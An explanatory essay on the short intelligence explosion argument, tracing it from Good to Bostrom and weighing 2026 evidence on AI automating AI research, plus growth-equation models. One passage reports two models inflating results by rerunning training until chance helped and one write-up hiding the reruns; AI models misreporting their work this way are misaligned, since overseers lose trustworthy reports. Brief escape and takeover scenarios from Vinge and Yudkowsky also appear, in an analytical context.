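# The short intelligence explosion argument: its claims, the objections to it and its use in outreach

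## What the argument says and where it comes from

The short intelligence explosion argument goes roughly as follows. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are doing more and more AI research, and at some point they will do it at least as well as the best people. They will then build better systems, which will build better ones again, faster and faster, until the newest are far more capable than any human. Those systems will determine what happens to the world, and nothing guarantees that their goals will match people's. So people have to work out how to give AI systems good values before this process starts, because afterwards may be too late.

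People who worry about the risks of AI often tell it to newcomers at about that length, and it sounds like a single thought. It is really five claims, and they call for quite different evidence:

1. AI systems will match or exceed people at AI research.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next.
3. The process runs far past human level before anything stops it.
4. The resulting systems will then shape the future.
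5. Their values will not be good by default, so people must do the work of making them good beforehand.

Developers make a modern AI system by *training* it: they run a program with billions of adjustable numbers on enormous amounts of data, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Training a system, running it and testing methods for the next one all use *compute*, or computing power. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems improve AI systems, including by building successors, and the improved systems then do the next round of work. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which this makes AI ability rise so fast that years of progress happen in months or less. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers, or humanity, want it to pursue.

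A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, though writers differ on how far it must exceed them. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects wordings from nearly thirty publications. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one of the most demanding definitions, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

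### Capability and control

Claims 1 to 3 are about how capable AI systems become and how quickly, while claims 4 and 5 are about what ends up in control and what its goals are. A person can accept either half without the other. Someone may be convinced that AI will speed up its own development and still expect rival companies, governments and physical obstacles to keep any system from running the world. Someone else may accept that the systems will become powerful but think that training on human writing, with human correction, will make them decent enough. Even if machines overtake people only after sixty years of ordinary engineering, with no intelligence explosion, they could still end up in charge and with the wrong goals.

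The two halves of the argument meet in claim 5, at the word "beforehand". If AI improves slowly, developers can put a flawed system into use, see what is wrong with it and train a better one. If it improves fast, they have time for few such rounds, perhaps only one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates the danger that people would understand and control less of automated AI research from the danger that they would have less time to respond to its results. A person can therefore think alignment is important without believing in an explosion, though an explosion would add a deadline for solving it.

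None of the five claims includes a date for the deadline, however. Someone who expects AI systems to match human researchers in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2090 can both accept every word of the short version.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the standard source for the argument. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

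Part of the argument holds up well. People build the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is about the best machine that people can design. But it designs machines better than people do, so it can design one better than itself. If the new machine is also a better designer, it can design a still better machine, and so on.

Good gives no reason to think that the steps will be large or quick. He uses the word "unquestionably" where claims 2 and 3 need an argument. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, every machine is better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first gain. Alternatively, the steps could stay the same size while each takes twice as long as the one before. Good's reasoning holds in both cases, but there is no explosion.

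In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers credits the basic argument to Good and names a premise that would close the gap. This "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham quotes, says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether this holds for AI research is an empirical question.

Good also assumed a more capable machine than the modern argument does. His machine beats people at everything, while Claim 1 requires only a system that is good at AI research, even if it is very bad at diplomacy or surgery.

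In the best-known sentence of the paper, Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, and Cunningham omits it too. The condition is an early and rather odd form of claim 5, since the machine must already be docile before anyone can learn from it how to keep it docile.

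*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes a 1959 remark by Good on the importance of giving such machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good was explaining that a ready hand on the power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and later replace them with robots. The timeline also includes precursors of the explosion idea. John von Neumann said in 1949 that automata below a certain complexity can produce only simpler automata, while above it the process "can become explosive". Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage.

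Yet Good opened the 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He accepted that an intelligence explosion would follow, but he treated control of the machine as a condition that people could meet. His conclusion that people should hurry is consistent with claims 1 to 3. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, Good wrote in an unpublished 1998 statement that he had come to suspect such a machine would lead to human extinction.

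Good also offered dates, separately from his reasoning. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketches a route from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then to one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for all this was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

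Both dates passed without the machine being built. That counts against Good as a forecaster, but not against his conditional claim that if such a machine is built, better ones will follow. The claim includes no date, so the passage of time cannot refute it, but anyone who wants to know whether to worry this decade needs other evidence.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its most famous name, "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the word for a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It describes a limit on prediction, whereas "intelligence explosion" describes a mechanism. Vinge's singularity did not require AI, because his possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence also included large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

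Vinge took the idea of the runaway from Good, but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not believe that people could keep it locked up, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. This is claim 4, which Good's paper mostly did not address. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast, unlike Good's, could still come true.

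The argument's vocabulary took its current form around 2001, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is that a single "seed AI", an AI designed to improve itself, becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky told designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. This was partly a safety margin, like building a bridge to carry more than the expected traffic, but he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. Most of the document is about how to give such a system good goals, and it thus joined the intelligence explosion, the AI's power and its values into one problem.

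In that text Yudkowsky wrote of "recursive self-enhancement". The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in the abstract of his chapter from the following year, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), which was not printed until 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then linked the terms "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage that Cunningham quotes, an early AI designs an improved version of itself, and this recursive self-improvement may continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion.

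### From a program that rewrites itself to a company that automates its research

The idea of a seed AI dates from a time when people pictured AI as an ordinary program, a text that a programmer writes and can revise. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, defines it as an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. In a hypothetical scenario from another LessWrong entry, the AI acts alone, with no staff or budget. It gets hold of more computers over the internet and uses them to work out molecular nanotechnology. It then has a large section of bedrock turned into a supercomputer, which it uses to search for better designs for itself.

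Modern training doesn't fit that picture well. A trained system's abilities sit in billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can revise line by line like code. To get a much better system, a company usually trains a new one with better data, a better procedure or more compute. AI therefore has to take over the research of a whole organisation. Toner and colleagues define AI research and development to include collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, designing better hardware and building tools for AI models to use. They divide the core work roughly between research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and decide which of them get compute, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs and fix what breaks.

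In the scenario that most worried the workshop participants, AI takes over a growing share of AI research until it does all of it, and capabilities then expand rapidly if no lasting bottleneck appears. Participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible, but disagreed about how likely this scenario is and whether progress will speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues note that some observers put today's AI research tools in the same class as spreadsheets.

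AI companies still use the old phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the newer version of the idea. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies it to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that each version of Claude could then build the next without human involvement. Anthropic added that "we are not there yet".

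But "recursive self-improvement" is also used more loosely. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity begins to speed up and the speedup compounds. Cunningham quotes both. A company could truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun in the prosaic sense while the maximalist version is still some way off, so a newcomer needs to ask which one a speaker means.

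In the new picture, a company has to wait for experiments and training runs and has to buy chips, whereas a program that edits its own code might repeat the loop as fast as its processor allows. Claims 2 and 3 now depend on how much these constraints slow the company down. Several companies may also reach the same stage within months of one another, so Yudkowsky's single AI with near-absolute power is a much less natural starting point for claim 4.

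The problem is different for claim 5. A seed AI could perhaps keep its goals fixed while it rewrote everything else, but a successor gets its values from a new round of training, and they may not match those of the system that built it. Good noticed part of this problem in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

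Claim 1 benefits most from the change. In 2001 there was no seed AI to examine, so sceptics and believers could do little more than compare intuitions. AI companies now exist, their researchers' work can be described, and an outsider with enough access could find out how much of it AI systems already do.

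## Can AI systems take over AI research?

Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. To show that a real system met this definition, someone would have to show that it also surpasses people at law, poetry and every other intellectual activity.

Claim 1 requires only that AI systems be good at AI research, which people can test task by task. But in the modern argument, this ability doesn't follow from a definition. Its proponents have to show that AI systems can do the job, so it matters what the job consists of.

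### The tasks in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first think of ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which includes writing code and collecting data. Next they run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the computation over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

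AI systems now play some part in every stage of AI research, but how much they contribute varies widely. They are strongest at coding. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that the vast majority of people Clark meets at the leading companies code entirely through AI systems. AI also helps chart results and find patterns across runs, but Chan and colleagues found little data on how well it monitors large training runs. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, or *benchmarks*, though this is much easier than coming up with ideas.

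_Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a finer list. It breaks the job into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects. The ratings are Epoch AI's own and admittedly subjective. The list is useful mainly because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and a rising benchmark score may reflect progress on only a handful of the tasks.

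Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* sets out what a person has to believe to expect substantial automation soon. One of these beliefs is that a great deal of AI research reduces to software engineering, and much of the disagreement over claim 1 is about whether it does.

### Anthropic's figures

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company warns that counting lines measures quantity over quality. Claude often works out the method as well as writing the code, but its share of the code could approach 100% while people still made every important decision.

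A second figure is more directly relevant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude *led*: under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work Claude led, so this falls short of Epoch AI's level 5. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may well have been too generous to Claude's work. That would inflate the 26%, but it would explain the rise only if the ratings had also become more generous between February and August.

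Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic also repeats the same experiment with each new Claude model. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

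In another project, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using other tools.) The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

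Anthropic's closest thing to a test of judgement uses 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase is some evidence that the models' judgement improved, but the win rates are much weaker evidence of how the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The researchers might win easily at moments picked at random.

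### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

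where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty in human hours. It is not the time for which the model works, and a model fails half the tasks at its own horizon. People who need more reliable work have to look at shorter tasks: if *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

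*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

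METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for METR's uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people were given METR's harder tasks. If they were, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

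A larger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from models' general benchmark scores, with figures OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would mean only a delay of about eighteen months, or five doublings. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean the gap is widening.

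METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a much lower level.

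### Two tests of whole research projects

A system that performs well on separate tasks may still be unable to carry a project from an idea to a result. In 2026, two groups directly tested whether systems could do this.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI experiment that compared AI models' work with a training method human researchers had recently published. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during the later part of its training. The two models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. Each was asked to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch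 AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. They wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results, but Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. If a person has to check every result, an automated researcher saves less labour than it seems to.

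Epoch AI then tried newer models, whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea they could recall, as well as coming up with ideas of their own.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the kind of data a model receives. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and processor time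 for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for the conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them after weak negative results and then presented those results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

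The sample of two papers is small. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could lead them to reject a borderline paper, but it hardly explains scores of 1 and 2. Repeating the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular view of recursive self-improvement, and that this could influence their research.

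The more serious limitation is that companies have since released stronger models. Some indirect evidence about these comes from Epoch AI, which also tests models on its staff's ordinary work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average in October. A later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including those two newer ones. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. This work did not include inventing a training method, so the results do not settle how the newest models would do in the other two tests.

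### Why the results seem to conflict

Claude can make a training program run 52 times faster, but Claude agents write papers that their graders call bizarre. Most of the difference comes from how easy the work is to check. Tests show whether a program works, and a timer shows whether it got faster. Developers can therefore use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way for abilities that are harder to check.

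Research judgement gives a much poorer signal. It may take a year to learn whether a question was worth asking, and experts disagree even then. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) also rated generating ideas as harder to automate than engineering.

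Checkability can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's task and Anthropic's project on weak supervision both had numerical scores, yet the models failed at Epoch AI's task, while the agents in Anthropic's project did far better than the people. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the score. In Epoch AI's test, every attempt required an expensive training run, and chance alone could make a useless method look good. A score that is slow to obtain and partly random is not much of a guide, and a good researcher has to know when to distrust it.

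Anthropic answers the objection that people still do the part that matters by arguing that breakthrough ideas in AI come years apart and most progress in between is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that. Models may also acquire research taste in time, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Import AI's reply to a reader was very confident about further gains in engineering but conceded that the evidence on paradigm-shifting insights is thin.

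The first half of the reply changes the claim, because if people still choose the directions while AI does the rest, AI systems have not matched people at AI research, even though research may speed up a great deal. This "prosaic" version of self-improvement still depends on people for one step. AI as Normal Technology predicts that optimising checkable tasks will bring faster progress on narrow matters such as efficiency, but no explosion. Neither side can yet prove its case because, as Kirgis and colleagues admit, nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

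The second half is a prediction, and it could plausibly come true. A reliable automatic judge of research would supply the missing score, and companies could train models against it. In the Kirgis experiment, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise bad research or would reject any paper. Someone would need to run the same reviewers on good papers to find out.

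As of December 2026, claim 1 holds for much of the coding and optimisation in AI research, but AI systems have not matched good researchers across a whole open-ended project in any published test. The trend favours the claim but does not establish when the rest of the work could be automated. Toner and colleagues judge the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how the automation will proceed.

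### Is there one thing called intelligence?

Some critics think the question is badly posed. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension along which a machine could pass humans. Minds combine many kinds of thinking in different amounts, and a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns outdoes people at one of them. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, added that what a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings and culture, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

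These objections do real damage to Good's version, which needs a machine that is ahead on every dimension. Claim 1 needs one that is ahead in a single occupation, and people can compare two researchers' work without a general theory of intelligence. Chollet's point about surroundings also loses force when the system works inside an AI company, which already has the data, the machines and the accumulated code. (It regains some if the surroundings themselves have to improve before the research can.)

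However, Kelly's point also applies within AI research, which isn't one ability either. Models are far better than people at speeding up code but worse at deciding when to abandon an idea, and averaging the two doesn't show whether they can do the job. If every task on Epoch AI's list were essential, AI couldn't fully automate research until it could do the task it is worst at.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" require a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Time horizons use a fixed unit of time, but the same increase in time horizon does not always mean the same improvement. When Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks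 and 26 AI systems, the difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researchers can still test whether an AI system does research as well as a person. But the lack of a suitable scale is a problem for any argument that relies on *how much* more intelligent each system is than the last, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis does.

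### Is there a "self" that improves?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. In one respect the answer hardly matters. Good's machine designs a different machine, and an AI company trains a new model, so the argument would be unaffected if people spoke instead of AI systems that improve AI systems.

But the answer also depends on what counts as part of the loop. Something has to distinguish better systems from worse ones, and Salvaggio cites a technical paper that describes every such loop as a bet that some signal can replace human judgement. If people choose the problem and write the scoring rules, as they did in Anthropic's weak-supervision project, then the company is improving itself with its staff's help, and its success is not evidence that the loop would continue without them.

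Salvaggio also worries that the agents in a large team are too alike. They are usually copies of one trained model, and a closed loop of copies may amplify the same noise with each round, like a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. The Kirgis experiment, which Salvaggio offers as an illustration, fits only in part, since its agents began with several reasonable hypotheses and then gave them up on poor evidence. The study's coauthors disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity, bad judgement or an inability to change course. The weak-supervision project is evidence against this worry, since its parallel agents shared their findings and still closed nearly the whole gap, though they used a score that people had written for them.

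## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Suppose AI systems come to match people across all of AI research. They will improve AI, and the improved systems will be better researchers, or at least more numerous. Claim 2 is that each round of improvement in this feedback loop makes the next one faster. Many feedback loops die away instead, and Good's argument doesn't establish that this one would speed up. Mathematics alone can't establish it either, though it can show what the answer depends on.

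### Proportional gains

Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis to fill the gap in Good's argument. Under this thesis, gains in intelligence compound. If a system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can always design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Chalmers also noted that the thesis could fail if the gains shrank from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Good's reasoning did not rule out this kind of halving.

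Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion that comes from the nature of intelligence itself. The reply is that Turing and an average person differ fairly little in their ability to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Small gains in ability may therefore produce large gains in what the designer can make.

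Even if the thesis is true, it does not establish claim 2, because it doesn't cover how long each generation takes to build. If every generation is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build, intelligence grows exponentially, at 10% a year. It eventually becomes enormous, but each doubling takes as long as the one before. For the doublings to get shorter, either the percentage gain per generation has to grow or the generations have to come faster. Chalmers expected the generations to come faster, since later systems would run on much faster hardware than a human brain.

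### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put the question in economic terms. An AI can use its intellectual labour to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more intellectual labour. Whether each improvement speeds up the next depends on the return on this "cognitive reinvestment".

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, set off in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

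The neutron count took two minutes to double because the pile relied on delayed neutrons. Uranium releases about 0.6% of its neutrons after a delay and the rest at once, and *k* was above 1 only with the delayed ones included. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round multiplies the count, and the same is true of AI research.

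For AI, Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one because many problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI progress resembles the world economy, which has compounded at a fairly steady rate for decades. If *k* is far above 1, there is an explosion. One argument for an explosion is that better brains did not become exponentially harder to evolve, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Another is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its own in better hardware and algorithms.

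Yudkowsky called this use of evolution "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about AI companies, which search for improvements very differently from natural selection. The reactor comparison shows how a reaction keeps itself going, but claim 2 requires the growth rate to rise. If *k* stays at 2.3, a figure Yudkowsky gives for a nuclear explosion, the neutrons double at regular intervals, however short, so the growth rate stays constant.

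### The growth equation

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) offers a toy model in which each improvement can speed up the next. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Once there are enough new papers, an AI researcher needs only half as much compute, so the same chips can run two.

Suppose the first such doubling takes two papers, and so two months. If the next takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues but each doubling takes longer, which Eth and Davidson, like Yudkowsky, call a fizzle. If the three doublings instead need two, three and four and a half papers, they take two months, one and a half months and a little over one month. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress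 speeds up only if the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

Economists have an equation for this. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In the AI version, *A* is software efficiency, or how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast *A* is rising. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for researcher productivity. Whether each improvement speeds up the next depends on the exponents *λ* and *β*.

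*λ* (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at the same time do not usually make twice as much progress, because some of them repeat one another's work or have to coordinate. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If *λ* is 1, nobody wastes any effort, so progress doubles.

*β* (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the *β* in METR's time-horizon curve.) Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by *A*. The left side is then the growth rate, the percentage by which efficiency rises in a given time:

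growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency divides its growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had also grown exponentially.

Automation supplies researchers in another way. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute *C* that runs them multiplied by their efficiency:

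L = C · A

Putting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

An explosion with *C* fixed is a *software-only explosion*, in which better algorithms and training drive progress while the stock of chips stays the same. Only *A* can then change on the right-hand side. As efficiency rises, its growth rate rises if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and falls if *λ*/*β* is below 1. If *λ*/*β* equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially.

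When research effort grows steadily, the ratio λ/β, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can try to measure this ratio without knowing *λ* or *β* separately.

The letter *r* means different things in different papers. Eth and Davidson use it for the returns to research, which is λ/β here. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because progress starts to accelerate at *r* = 1 on either definition. Away from 1, the two values can differ. For example, if *λ* is 1 and *β* is one third, the returns are 3 but the exponent is about 1.67.

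### Two worked cases

Take *λ* as 0.6 and suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes six months. These numbers are only illustrations.

Let *β* be 0.5, so that the returns to research are 1.2. When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, and this multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 1.41. On balance the growth rate goes up by about 7%. The next doubling is about 7% shorter than the first and takes 5.6 months, the one after takes 5.2 months, and so on. Because every doubling takes the same fraction of the time of the one before, the whole infinite series adds up to a finite total:

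6 months / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months, or about 7.5 years

In the equation, efficiency passes every finite level before that date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote, or a singularity.

If *β* is instead 0.857, the returns are 0.7. The larger workforce still multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but the harder ideas divide it by 1.81. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last: 6 months, then 7.2, then 8.6. The table compares both cases with exponential growth.

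| Gain in software efficiency | β = 0.5 (returns 1.2) | β = 0.6 (returns 1) | β = 0.857 (returns 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| About 1 million-fold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 88 years |
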